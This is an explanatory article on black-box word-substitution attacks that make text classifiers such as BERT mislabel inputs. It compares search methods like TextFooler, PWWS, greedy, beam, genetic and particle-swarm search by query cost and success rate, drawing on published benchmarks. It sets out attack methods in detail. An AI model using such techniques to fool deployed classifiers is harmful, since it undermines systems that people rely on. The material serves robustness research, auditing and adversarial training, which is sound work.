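# Queries, changed words and success in black-box attacks on language models

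## What does a black-box text attack do, and how are its costs counted?

A text classifier is a language model that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. A black-box text attack changes words in a text until the classifier puts it into the wrong category, using only the classifier's replies as a guide. Researchers have run these attacks on small neural networks, on BERT (a language model that Google published in 2018) and, more recently, on large language models used as classifiers. Getting a chat model to produce forbidden content is a separate subject with its own methods.

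In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) used their attack TextFooler on a review from the Movie Review dataset (MR). The dataset consists of single sentences about films, averaging about 20 words, each labelled positive or negative. The review reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." A classifier correctly labelled it negative. TextFooler then replaced "contrived" with "engineered", "situations" with "circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier labelled the new version positive, although it is still a negative review.

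The classifier here is the victim model. Each text the attacker sends it is one query, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may send for one review. "Engineered" is a candidate, a replacement that the attack may try for "contrived". There are usually other candidates for "contrived", and for many other words in the review. The search space is the set of all versions of the review that the permitted candidates can produce. The search method is the rule for choosing which of these versions to send to the victim model, and in what order.

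### What the attacker knows

In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data. Jin and colleagues allow the attacker only to submit texts and read the model's outputs. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can use its gradients to compute how strongly each word affects the output. An attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the altered texts will fool the real target too. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) treats this as a separate category because it requires training data and much more computing.

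Black-box attacks differ in what the attacker receives from each query. In a score-based attack, which many papers call "soft-label", the attacker receives the probability that the model assigns to each class. In a label-only attack ("hard-label" or "decision-based"), the attacker receives only the most probable class. In an example from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), a classifier rated an enthusiastic film review positive with 93% probability. After "incredible" was changed to "astonishing", "masterful" to "proficient" and "developed" to "crafted", it rated the review negative with 58.14% probability. Since there are only two classes, the probability of "positive" had dropped to about 42%. An attacker who receives scores can measure how much each swap changes that probability and keep the swaps that lower it. An attacker who receives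 only labels can't see this partial progress, because the model returns "positive" until the probability falls below 50%.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *LBA* that most commercial interfaces return no confidence scores, and Maheshwary and colleagues also call it unrealistic to assume that scores are available. Both papers state this as a premise and give no count of services. Where an interface returns no scores, score-based results describe an attacker with better information than a real one would have.

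### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, an open-source library with implementations of 16 published attacks, splits every attack into the same four components.

The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. Usually any wrong label counts as success (an untargeted attack), but a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. The transformation generates altered texts, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym. The constraints are yes-or-no tests on the altered texts, such as a limit on the number of changed words or a minimum similarity to the original. The search method explores the altered texts that pass these tests. TextFooler, for example, has an untargeted goal and takes synonyms from word vectors. Its constraints cover word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity. Its greedy search tries replacing one word after another, starting with those that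 most affect the model's score.

The transformation and the constraints together define the search space, and the search method looks for an attack within it. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) defines this space as the set of all texts T(x) that the transformation T can make from the original x and that satisfy every constraint C_j(x, T(x)). Some attacks insert, delete or exchange letters instead of words. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) attributes the dominance of word substitution to the fact that even slight changes to letters easily break grammar.

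### Where the synonyms come from

Most candidate replacement words come from four sources, two of which are WordNet and HowNet. WordNet is a lexical database of English that records relations between words, including synonymy. HowNet is a knowledge base in Chinese and English that describes words by their sememes, the small units of meaning that make them up. Two words with the same sememes can replace each other.

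Word vectors represent each word as a point in a space of many dimensions. Ordinary vectors place words close together if they occur in similar surroundings, so antonyms such as "good" and "bad" can end up close together. Counter-fitted vectors correct for this by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. TextFooler takes up to 50 of a word's nearest neighbours in this space and keeps only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose these values by trial. A longer list or a lower threshold gives more varied candidates, but the resulting text strays further from the original.

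The last source of replacement words is a masked language model, such as BERT. The attack hides a word, and the model predicts replacements that fit the rest of the sentence. BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE, three of the attacks in TextAttack, work this way. The replacements tend to fit the grammar well, but they can mean the opposite of the original word.

All four sources produce some bad candidates, so attacks filter them. A common filter keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, and many attacks don't change function words such as "the". Some errors still get through. For example, Jin and colleagues report that their attack changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", and "biking" to "motorcycle".

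### How attacks score similarity

To check a whole sentence, most attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a sentence into a vector of numbers. If u is the vector of the original and v that of the altered text, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

Sim = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The check can prevent poor substitutions. Without it, TextFooler changed "place" in "a south of the border melrose place" to "mise", but with it, TextFooler chose "spot". The score is a rough measure, though, and Jin and colleagues found that it becomes more stable only when a text is longer than about ten words.

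How strict a similarity threshold is also depends on the measure. Yoo and colleagues require an angular similarity of at least 0.9. Angular similarity, as usually defined, falls linearly with the angle, so this threshold allows an angle of up to 18 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95. They check similarity with USE in one of their search spaces and with BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using BERT's vectors, in the other two.

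### The measures

The **attack success rate** is the share of originally correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a permitted change that makes the model err. Texts that the model gets wrong from the start do not count. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, for instance, send each text to the victim model unaltered first and skip it if the label is already wrong. Many papers print the model's accuracy before and after the attack instead, and the conversion is simple:

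attack success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of 86.6% among the reviews BERT classified correctly before the attack. The rate would be 88.5% if the reviews BERT already misclassified also counted as successes.

The **query count** is the number of texts sent to the victim model. Researchers must decide which queries to include. Label-only attacks often begin with a crude altered text that already fools the model and then improve it. Guo and colleagues count the queries used to find that first text toward the budget. Liu and colleagues store every reply, so a repeated text adds nothing to the count. Averaging the counts over many texts raises a further difficulty, which belongs with the comparison of results.

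**Wall-clock time** is the elapsed time of the attack, including work done outside the victim model. Yoo and colleagues use the average number of queries as a proxy for it, and Liu and colleagues say that queries generally use the most computation. But LBA, the attack of Guo and colleagues, also checks each new text before querying the victim model. It computes the text's USE similarity, uses the language model GPT-2 to estimate its fluency, and runs a grammar checker. The query count doesn't include the time these checks take.

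The **share of changed words**, which papers call the perturbation rate, is the number of replaced words divided by the length of the text. For an original with the words w_1 to w_L and an altered text with the words w′_1 to w′_L:

share of changed words = (1/L) · Σ 1(w_i ≠ w′_i), summed over i = 1, …, L

The term 1(w_i ≠ w′_i) equals 1 where the words differ and 0 where they agree. Two swaps in a review of 20 words give 2/20, or 10%. The formula assumes that both texts have the same number of words in matching positions, so it suits substitution but not insertion. In very short texts, the share can also depend heavily on whether punctuation is counted. Maheshwary and colleagues changed BERT's classification of "Highly watchable stuff." from positive to negative by replacing "Highly" with "Exceedingly". That changes a third of the text, or a quarter if the full stop counts as a unit. They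 discard altered texts with a share above 25%, so the counting method can decide whether such an attack counts as a success. Papers usually average the share over successful attacks only, as Chen and colleagues do.

### The attacker's problem

With these measures the task fits on one line. Given a classifier f and a text X with the correct label y, find an altered text X′ such that

f(X′) ≠ y, share of changed words ≤ ρ, Sim(X, X′) ≥ τ, queries used ≤ B

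Chen and colleagues define the attacker's task as flipping the label with at most B queries, while changing at most a share ρ of the words and keeping a similarity of at least τ to the original text. The attacker can check the limits on changed words and similarity without querying the victim model. Only checking whether the label has flipped requires a query, so queries are the scarce resource.

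Other researchers optimise one of the limits instead of fixing it in advance. Maheshwary and colleagues look for the text most similar to the original that still fools the model, and Guo and colleagues look for the most similar and fluent one within a fixed budget. These attacks continue after their first success because they may still find a better altered text.

The obvious method would be to try everything. Suppose that a text has W words and each word has T candidates. Every position then offers T + 1 choices, the candidates and the original word, and the positions combine freely. Leaving out the unaltered text, Yoo and colleagues arrive at

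(T + 1)^W − 1

altered texts. For a review of 20 words with 10 candidates each, this is 11^20 − 1, or about 6.7 × 10^20. At a thousand queries a second, the attacker would need some 21 billion years.

A tight limit on changed words greatly reduces the number of possible texts, but still leaves too many to test them all. If only two of the 20 words may change, and each has 10 substitutes, there are 20 × 10 = 200 texts with one swap and 190 × 100 = 19,000 with two, or 19,200 in total. Guo and colleagues set budgets of only 50, 100 and 150 queries for MR reviews. Testing every option is impossible for longer texts. In a review of 215 words, the average length in the IMDB film review dataset, a limit of 10% permits 21 changes, and the number of altered texts exceeds 10^49. A efficient way to find the best answer is also unlikely to exist, since Liu and colleagues class the problem as NP-hard,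 meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Practical attacks therefore use heuristics, which may miss a solution that exists. Some rank the words and work down the list, while others evolve a population of altered texts.

### Who cares about the costs

Each query may cost an attacker money, and a long run of nearly identical texts may attract attention. Guo and colleagues give both as reasons for small query budgets.

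Defenders run the same attacks on their own models. One use is adversarial training, which adds the altered texts and their correct labels to the training data. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT this way on MR, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the share of words the attack had to change rose from 16.7% to 21.0%. The gain is modest and requires many altered texts. Yoo and colleagues argue that a faster search can be better for adversarial training even if it succeeds less often.

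Auditors want to know how easily a model fails, so they have to pay for queries on a whole test set. Against BERT, TextFooler needed 166 queries on average per MR review, or about 166,000 for 1,000 reviews. For fake-news articles, which averaged 885 words, it needed 4,403 queries each, or about 4.4 million for 1,000 articles. An auditor can limit the number of queries to save money, but a low success rate may then mean only that the search stopped too early.

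## How do the main search methods spend their queries?

The classic search methods for word substitution are all score-based. Yoo and colleagues turn the probability F_y(X′) of the correct class y into a score that the search tries to raise:

score(X′) = 1 − F_y(X′)

The methods differ mainly in how many texts they score before they choose a swap. Suppose a review has W = 20 words with T = 10 candidates for each word, and an attack succeeds once it has changed three words. The query counts for this review are calculated from the published pseudocode and code, not measured. They exclude the single query for the original text and assume that an attack changes each word at most once, a rule Yoo and colleagues impose on every method they test.

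### Ranking the words first

TextFooler begins by finding out which words matter. It deletes the first word of the review, sends the other 19 to the victim model, puts the word back, deletes the second word, and so on. Jin and colleagues define the importance of a word w_i as the resulting drop in the probability of the correct class Y:

I(w_i) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w_i)

If deleting a word flips the label, the word's importance score also includes the rise in the probability of the new class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates the review about contrived situations 90% negative. Deleting "contrived" lowers that to 60%, so the word's importance is 0.30. If deleting only "totally" lowered it from 90% to 40%, the label would flip, and the importance would be (0.9 − 0.4) + (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.0. With two classes, the extra term doubles the score of any word whose deletion flips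 the label.

The ranking takes W queries, here 20. None of the queried texts can be the finished attack, because each is missing a word and the attack may only substitute words. In the pseudocode, TextFooler discards stop words such as "the" only after ranking them, so it uses avoidable queries on words that it will never change.

TextFooler then turns to the most important word. It collects the candidates, removes those that fail the checks on part of speech and sentence similarity, and sends one version of the review for each remaining candidate. If at least one version flips the label, TextFooler returns the flipped version most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the swap that lowers the probability of the correct class the most, if any swap lowers it, and moves on to the next word. It tests all ten candidates for a word even if the first one works, and the extra queries let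 it choose between several successful texts.

Ranking the words and then testing candidates for three of them therefore takes 20 + 3 × 10 = 50 queries. Trying the words in random order would save the 20 ranking queries, which is as many as it takes to test the candidates for two words. So ranking reduces the total if it spares the attacker from testing more than two unhelpful words, or more than W/T words in general.

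An important word can still be a poor target for substitution. Deleting "terrible" from a review may change the score a lot, while replacing it with "horrific" or "dreadful" changes almost nothing because they are just as negative. TextFooler uses its ten queries on such a word and gains little. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with PWWS, a method that tests the synonyms before ranking the words.

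For every word, PWWS sends one text in which "unknown" stands in place of the word, and one text for each synonym in WordNet. The drop caused by "unknown" is the word's saliency, S_i. The largest drop that any synonym achieves is ΔP_i. The words then go in descending order of

H_i = softmax(S)_i · ΔP_i, where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / Σ e^(S_k), summed over all words k

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. If the saliencies in a text lie between 0 and 0.5, the largest weight is at most about 1.65 times the smallest, so the order often depends mainly on how much each word's best synonym lowers the probability. For example, one word might have a saliency of 0.5 and a best synonym that lowers the probability by 0.10, while another has a saliency of 0.1 and a best synonym that lowers it by 0.20. The first word's weight is about 1.5 times as large, but 1.5 ×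 0.10 is less than 0.20, so PWWS changes the second word first, whereas a ranking by saliency alone would start with the first word.

The order in which an attack tries words can make a large difference to how many it replaces. In attacks on a convolutional network that classified IMDB reviews, Ren and colleagues kept the rule for choosing synonyms the same and varied the word order. Going through the review from beginning to end replaced 15.1% of the words, ordering by saliency alone replaced 14.4%, and PWWS replaced 3.8%. Saliency alone was hardly better than reading order in this test, although computing it takes extra queries.

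PWWS makes 20 + 20 × 10 = 220 queries before the first swap to find a better order. After that, both the order and the replacements are fixed, so the attacker only has to check the label after each swap. Three swaps bring the total to 223.

However, PWWS measures all the drops on the original text, and one swap can change how much the next one matters. Yoo and colleagues use a variant that keeps the PWWS order but rescores the candidates at each word with the earlier swaps in place. That takes 220 + 30 = 250 queries, or 240 if the attacker stores the replies, because the first ten texts repeat earlier queries. Their variant runs in TextAttack, which also omits the original method's step for names. There, Ren and colleagues replace a name with the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts of the correct class, which requires access to the dataset and its labels.

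### Scoring every swap in every round

Greedy search tries every candidate at every position in the first round, without using a ranking, and keeps the best swap. This takes 20 × 10 = 200 queries. With that swap in place, the second round tries every candidate at the 19 remaining positions, which takes 190 queries. The third round covers 18 positions and takes 180 queries, bringing the total to 570.

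Given the same candidates, the first round of greedy search sends exactly the synonym texts that PWWS sends. The other 370 queries let the attacker measure again after each swap. If "impossibly" and "contrived" both mark the review as negative, replacing one may make the other more or less important. Greedy search adjusts for this change, whereas the original PWWS uses only its first measurements.

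For k swaps, the count is

T · (kW − k(k − 1)/2)

If greedy search has to change all 20 words, this comes to 2,100 queries.

Greedy search never undoes a swap, so it can miss a better combination. Suppose that swap A lowers the model's confidence in the correct class from 90% to 70%, while swap B lowers it only to 75%. Adding more swaps to A lowers it to 60% at best, but B and a third swap, C, together lower it to 45% and flip the label. Greedy search keeps A, so it never tests B and C together without A.

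Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the b best texts after each round instead of one. It tries every permitted swap on each of them, pools the results and again keeps the best b. In the version Yoo and colleagues describe, the search ends when the best text in the pool fools the model. TextAttack implements greedy search as a beam search with b = 1, and its beam search uses b = 8 by default.

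At that width, the first round still takes 200 queries, because the search starts from one text. The second takes 8 × 190 = 1,520 and the third 8 × 180 = 1,440, for a total of about 3,160. The total is slightly lower if the attacker removes duplicates. For example, a text with swap A and a text with swap B both lead to the text with A and B. Any two texts in the beam share at most one successor, so eight texts produce at most 28 duplicates per round. Beam search can still miss a solution whose first swap ranks ninth.

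### Keeping a population of texts

Population-based methods also work on several texts at once, but they combine the texts and make some choices at random. They can undo a swap, too, since a new text may take the original word from an earlier text.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Its basic operation, Perturb, picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in the vector space. It looks up the word's eight nearest neighbours, and a language model keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words. Perturb queries the victim model with only these four and inserts the one that gives the desired wrong class the highest probability. With T = 10, each Perturb takes ten queries instead of four.

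The attack creates the first population by applying Perturb to the original text 60 times, which takes 600 queries at 10 queries each. If none of these texts fools the model, the algorithm keeps the best one unchanged for the next generation and fills the other 59 places with "children". To make each child, it draws two parents at random, favouring texts for which the model gives the wrong class a higher probability. It picks the word at each position from one parent or the other at random, then applies Perturb once to the result. Each later generation therefore takes 59 × 10 = 590 queries.

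A child that inherits one swap from each parent and gains another from Perturb has three changed words, so an attack with three swaps can succeed after 1,190 queries. If the parents have changed different words, though, a child has only a one in four chance of inheriting both swaps.

For short texts, many of the first 600 queries are redundant. All 60 calls of Perturb start from the same review, which has only 20 × 10 = 200 versions with one word swapped. If every word is equally likely to be picked, 60 random picks cover about 19 of the 20 words, or roughly 190 different texts. An attacker who stores replies can therefore build the first population with about 190 queries instead of 600. TextAttack caches model results by default, according to its *Goal Functions API Reference*. Perturb also returns the same best replacement whenever it picks the same word, so the first population contains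 at most 20 different texts.

Alzantot and colleagues tested whether keeping a population of texts helped by applying Perturb repeatedly to a single text instead. This fooled their model on 52% of IMDB reviews, compared with 97% for the full algorithm. They don't report query counts for this comparison, so some of the gain may come from the full algorithm making more queries.

Particle swarm optimisation takes its inspiration from flocks of birds. Computer scientists first used it to search continuous spaces, and Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, adapted it to words. Each of 60 texts is a "particle" that moves through the search space. The algorithm remembers the best text that each particle has reached, its individual best, and the best text that any particle has reached, the global best. It then works as follows:

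1. It creates 60 particles by replacing one word in the original text for each.
2. It queries the victim model with every particle and updates the individual and global bests.
3. It stops if any particle receives the desired wrong label.
4. Otherwise, it moves the particles by copying words into them, first from their individual bests and then from the global best.
5. It mutates some particles by replacing one more word and returns to step 2.

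Over 20 rounds, the probability that a particle moves towards its individual best falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the probability that it moves towards the global best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the best text towards the end.

When a particle moves, it copies each word with a probability that depends on a "velocity" v_d for that position d. The algorithm updates the velocity in every round:

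v_d ← ω · v_d + (1 − ω) · [I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]

Here x_d is the particle's current word, p_d the word in its individual best and g_d the word in the global best. The weight ω controls how much of the old velocity remains and falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−v_d)), converts the velocity into a probability. Zang and colleagues set I to 1 if the two words agree and to −1 if they differ. As written, this makes a particle less likely to copy the words in the better text that differ from its own. The code in TextAttack reverses the signs, which draws the particles towards the better texts.

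Moving the particles takes only 60 queries, one for each new text. The number of queries for a mutation depends on the implementation. Zang and colleagues describe it as replacing one word at random, which would need no further queries. But in TextAttack, the search first scores every possible one-word change to the particle. It finds the best candidate at each position and then draws one of these, with a probability proportional to the improvement. That takes up to 20 × 10 = 200 queries for one particle and up to 60 × 200 = 12,000 for a generation. The developers call the step "very slow" in a code comment. Yoo and colleagues describe the same scan, so their growth rate and measurements apply to this version.

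The first population is much cheaper. All its particles start from the same original, so one scan of 200 texts is enough for all of them. Later generations also tend to stay below 12,000, because the probability of a mutation falls as a particle moves away from the original:

P_m = max(0, 1 − 2 · share of changed words)

A particle with three changed words out of 20 has a 70% chance of mutating and 17 positions left to scan. If all 60 particles were in this state, a generation would take about 60 × 0.7 × 170 = 7,140 queries on average.

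Combining texts also takes work that the query count doesn't include. A mixture of two permitted texts may violate a constraint, such as one on similarity. For both population-based methods, TextAttack then retries the combination up to 20 times by default.

### How the counts grow with the length of the text

Yoo and colleagues summarise the query counts as growth rates, where b is the beam width, p is the population size and g is the number of generations. The last column shows the calculation for the 20-word review.

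| Search method | Growth rate | Queries for the 20-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking (TextFooler) | W·T | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| PWWS | W·T | 220 before the first swap, 223 in total |
| Greedy search | W²·T | 200 + 190 + 180 = 570 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b·W²·T | 200 + 1,520 + 1,440 = about 3,160 |
| Genetic algorithm, p = 60 | g·p·T | 600 to start, then 590 per generation |
| Particle swarm, p = 60 | g·p·W·T | 200 to start, then up to 12,000 per generation |

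TextFooler and PWWS have the same growth rate but use very different numbers of queries. TextFooler approaches W·T only if it has to work through the whole review, which would take 20 + 200 = 220 queries. PWWS uses that many before it changes any words.

The W² for greedy and beam search applies when the number of swaps grows with the length of the text. If three swaps are still enough for a 200-word review, greedy search needs 2,000 + 1,990 + 1,980 = 5,970 queries, about ten times as many as for 20 words. But if the attack has to change 15% of the words, as before, it needs 30 swaps and 55,650 queries. TextFooler needs 200 + 30 × 10 = 500 queries for 30 swaps, so greedy search uses about 111 times as many, compared with about 11 times as many for 20 words.

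The rate for the genetic algorithm doesn't depend on W, because Perturb tests the candidates for only one word at a time. With a limit of 20 generations, the algorithm sends at most 600 + 20 × 590 = 12,400 queries, however long the text is. Greedy search sends more than that, 13,950, for a 100-word review with 15 swaps. For the 20-word review, though, the genetic algorithm's first population alone takes more queries than the whole greedy search, unless the attacker stores replies. The genetic algorithm may also reach its maximum without success, so having a fixed maximum doesn't make long texts easier to attack.

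Particle swarm search can use by far the most queries, up to about 240,000 over 20 generations. The 20-word review has about 1.16 million versions with one, two or three swapped words, and greedy search tests 570 of them, or 0.05%.

### Why measured counts are lower

Real attacks usually need far fewer queries than this arithmetic suggests. Yoo and colleagues found that successful greedy attacks on BERT with short film reviews averaged between 35 and 214 queries, depending on where the candidate replacements came from.

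One reason is that ten candidates per word is often an overestimate. Zang and colleagues counted the substitutes for words in SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences that average 17 words. HowNet supplied an average of 11.0 per word, WordNet 3.1, and word vectors combined with a language model 3.3. With three candidates per word, greedy search would need 60 + 57 + 54 = 171 queries for the 20-word review.

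The constraints reduce the number of queries further, because TextAttack applies them before the search method sends anything to the victim model. Excluding stop words also reduces it. If eight of the 20 words are stop words, 12 positions remain, and three rounds with three candidates per word take 36 + 33 + 30 = 99 queries.

Many searches also end before the third swap. If one swap is enough, TextFooler can finish after 30 queries and PWWS after 221. Greedy and beam search both finish after 200, since beam width makes no difference until the second round. The averages Yoo and colleagues report cover only successful attacks, so they exclude searches that ran to the end and found nothing. A query budget can also cut long searches short, although TextAttack sets no limit by default.

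Allowing more candidates per word raises the number of queries. TextFooler uses 166 queries per MR review against BERT, more than three times the 50 queries in the example. Jin and colleagues allow up to 50 candidates per word, and with T = 50 the same calculation gives 20 + 3 × 50 = 170 queries. The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the calculation ignores both the filters, which remove some of the 50 candidates, and the queries TextFooler uses on words it ends up leaving unchanged.

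## How much extra success do extra queries buy?

The 2020 benchmark by Yoo and colleagues is the baseline for this question. They kept the substitution rules fixed and changed only the search method. Earlier papers often changed both at once, so either could have raised the success rate.

They attacked BERT on three datasets: Yelp (reviews of businesses), MR, and SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They also attacked an LSTM, an older type of neural network, and report its results on Yelp and MR. They used 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR. For each pairing of model and dataset, they took replacement words from counter-fitted vectors, HowNet or WordNet, which makes 15 scenarios in all. Within each scenario, every search method chose from the same candidate words, and the replacements had to pass the same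 tests of similarity and part of speech. The main runs had no query limit.

These are the results for BERT with HowNet candidates. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search method | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | MR: success | MR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 72.3% | 279 | 48.8% | 49 |
| Importance ranking (UNK) | 92.3% | 344 | 53.6% | 58 |
| PWWS | 95.1% | 1,300 | 73.6% | 205 |
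| Greedy search | 93.2% | 3,668 | 78.6% | 214 |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.3% | 11,015 | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 81.2% | 632 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 82.4% | 2,039 |

UNK works like TextFooler's ranking, but it replaces each word with an "unknown" marker instead of deleting it.

On the long Yelp reviews, beam search makes 58 times as many queries as importance ranking, and its success rate is 3.3 percentage points higher. On the short MR reviews, it makes 11 times as many, and its success rate is 27.6 points higher. The genetic algorithm makes 32 times as many queries as ranking on Yelp and succeeds less often. Across the 15 scenarios, it beats beam search of width 8 only once and makes more queries in 11.

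Particle swarm has the highest success rate in both columns. Yoo and colleagues found that, on average, it used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search and succeeded 1.2 percentage points more often. Both differences vary widely between scenarios. The ratio of queries ranges from 1.9 to 69, with a median of 3.7. The average of 6.3 excludes the most extreme scenario; including it raises the average to 10.8. The highest ratios come from short texts with few candidates, where beam search finishes almost at once. Two Yelp scenarios, BERT with counter-fitted vectors and BERT with WordNet, account for about two thirds of the gain in success.

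### The price of one more success

The table also gives a rough price for each additional success. Let S be the number of successes per 1,000 texts and Q the average number of queries per success. Moving from method 1 to method 2 then costs

(S₂Q₂ − S₁Q₁) / (S₂ − S₁)

queries per additional success. On Yelp, importance ranking spends 923 × 344, or about 318,000 queries, on its successes. Beam search spends 956 × 19,810, or about 18.9 million. It fools 33 more reviews, at about 564,000 queries each.

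| Change of method | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Random order to ranking | 580 | 150 |
| Ranking to PWWS | 33,000 | 600 |
| Ranking to beam search | 564,000 | 1,700 |
| Beam search to particle swarm | 4.1 million | 97,000 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The published averages leave out failed attacks, and a failed beam search can use very many queries, so the true figure for beam search is probably higher. The last row is based on only ten Yelp reviews and six MR reviews. Particle swarm makes random choices, so a repeat run could give a different number.

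On Yelp, PWWS gains 28 successes over ranking, compared with 33 for beam search, and makes one fifteenth as many queries per success as beam search. In the six Yelp scenarios, PWWS makes between a quarter and a half as many queries as greedy search, and its success rate ranges from 5 points lower to 2 points higher. Yoo and colleagues doubt that PWWS is useful, partly because it makes more queries than greedy search in 8 of the 15 scenarios, but all eight involve short texts.

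Ranking has no query limit in these runs, yet it fails on almost half of the MR reviews. The similarity threshold is a likely reason. Each swap takes the text further from the original, so an attack that begins with weak swaps may reach the threshold before it gets to the strong ones. PWWS fits this explanation: it starts with the words that have the most effective synonyms, and its success rate on MR is 20 points higher.

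### Success under a fixed budget

An average of 344 queries doesn't mean that a budget of 344 achieves 92.3%, since many reviews need more than the average. An attacker with a fixed budget needs a curve instead. For a budget B and N attacked texts, its height is

success(B) = (number of texts fooled within B queries) / N

Yoo and colleagues drew these curves for budgets of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and up to 3,000 on MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, success rates for the ranking methods rise early, greedy and beam search overtake them later, and the population-based methods lag behind. Random order succeeds more often than UNK ranking at the smallest budgets.

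Suppose a Yelp review has 157 words, 80 of which have five permitted replacements each. After 100 queries, an attack that tries words in random order has tested 20 words and may already have succeeded. An attack that ranks words by importance has not tested any replacements, because the ranking alone takes 157 queries. After 400 queries, the ranking attack has tested every replacement for the 48 most important of those 80 words. Greedy search has used all 400 queries on its first round and made one swap.

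After 1,950 queries, greedy search has made five swaps, choosing the best one available each time. If ranking has stopped improving by then, greedy search can reach a higher success rate. Beam search of width 8 needs more queries, with up to 3,160 in its second round alone.

The population-based methods start slowly because they use many queries on texts with only one or two swaps. For this review, the genetic algorithm uses 300 queries on its first population. TextAttack's implementation of particle swarm uses 400, then about 23,000 on its next round of mutations.

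How soon greedy search overtakes ranking depends on how far apart the two methods end up. On Yelp with HowNet, greedy search finishes less than one percentage point above UNK ranking, so it can only overtake near the end of its curve. On MR, greedy search must catch up by about 670 queries, and it may do so much earlier. Its successful attacks take 214 queries on average, so at most 32% of them can take more than about 670, because a larger share would push the average above 214. The other 68% of its successes are enough to match ranking's final success rate of 53.6%.

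SNLI is an exception, because ranking the words can take more queries than the rest of the attack. With counter-fitted vectors, greedy search fools BERT on 19.8% of the texts with 7 queries on average, while UNK ranking fools it on 19.3% with 22. When most words have no permitted replacement, testing every candidate takes fewer queries than ranking every word.

Two recent papers on label-only attacks, *PivotAttack* (2026) and *OASIS*, treat performance at different query budgets as a separate research question.

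### Why the returns diminish

The curves flatten because attacks succeed on the easiest texts first, so the texts that remain as the query budget grows are increasingly hard or impossible to attack. Some reviews need a single word swap, others need a rare combination of swaps, and some may have no permitted rewording that works.

Diminishing returns within a single text are a different matter. A function is submodular if adding an item never gains more later than it would have gained earlier. For an attack's score f, any set of swaps X contained in a larger set Y, and a further swap e, this means

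f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y)

If the score were submodular, a swap would never become more useful after other swaps, and the combinations that greedy search overlooks would matter less. Yoo and colleagues suggested that attacks on models like BERT might be close to submodular. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, found a submodular score for only one of 300 texts from three datasets. This doesn't rule out approximate submodularity, but it shows that swaps often reinforce each other.

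The same paper introduces a local search that uses this. Like greedy search, it makes the best available change at each step, but it can also restore an original word or swap one replacement for another. In attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews of up to 100 words, greedy search reached 91.2% success with 3,967 queries, local search 94.2% with 4,332, and particle swarm 94.8% with 5,375. On shorter film-review sentences, local search matched particle swarm at about 89.5% while making 344 queries instead of 1,642. So most of the additional success came from revising earlier choices, which didn't require a population of 60 texts.

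Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, cut the number of queries much further. Their attack uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the replies so far and uses it to choose the next texts to query. They compared it with particle swarm using the same HowNet candidates. Against BERT on Yelp, both methods reached 98.8% success, but particle swarm needed 86,611 queries per text and the new attack needed 283. On MR, both reached 90.9%, with 6,299 queries for particle swarm and 403 for the new attack.

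Their constraints differ from those of Yoo and colleagues, so the two studies' success rates aren't directly comparable. But the comparison within the study shows that an attack can gain the last few points of success without tens of thousands of queries. The two methods also had identical success rates in five of the seven main HowNet tests. This suggests that both had found nearly every solution, in which case more queries would not have helped.

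Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) reran part of the original benchmark in *Don't Search for a Search Method* and found that very simple attacks did surprisingly well. One inserts random candidates, keeps those that lower the model's confidence, and goes through the text repeatedly. On MR with counter-fitted vectors, it fooled BERT on 17.3% of reviews with 15 queries, while beam search reached 21.8% with 175. The random attack had the advantage of being able to change the same word more than once.

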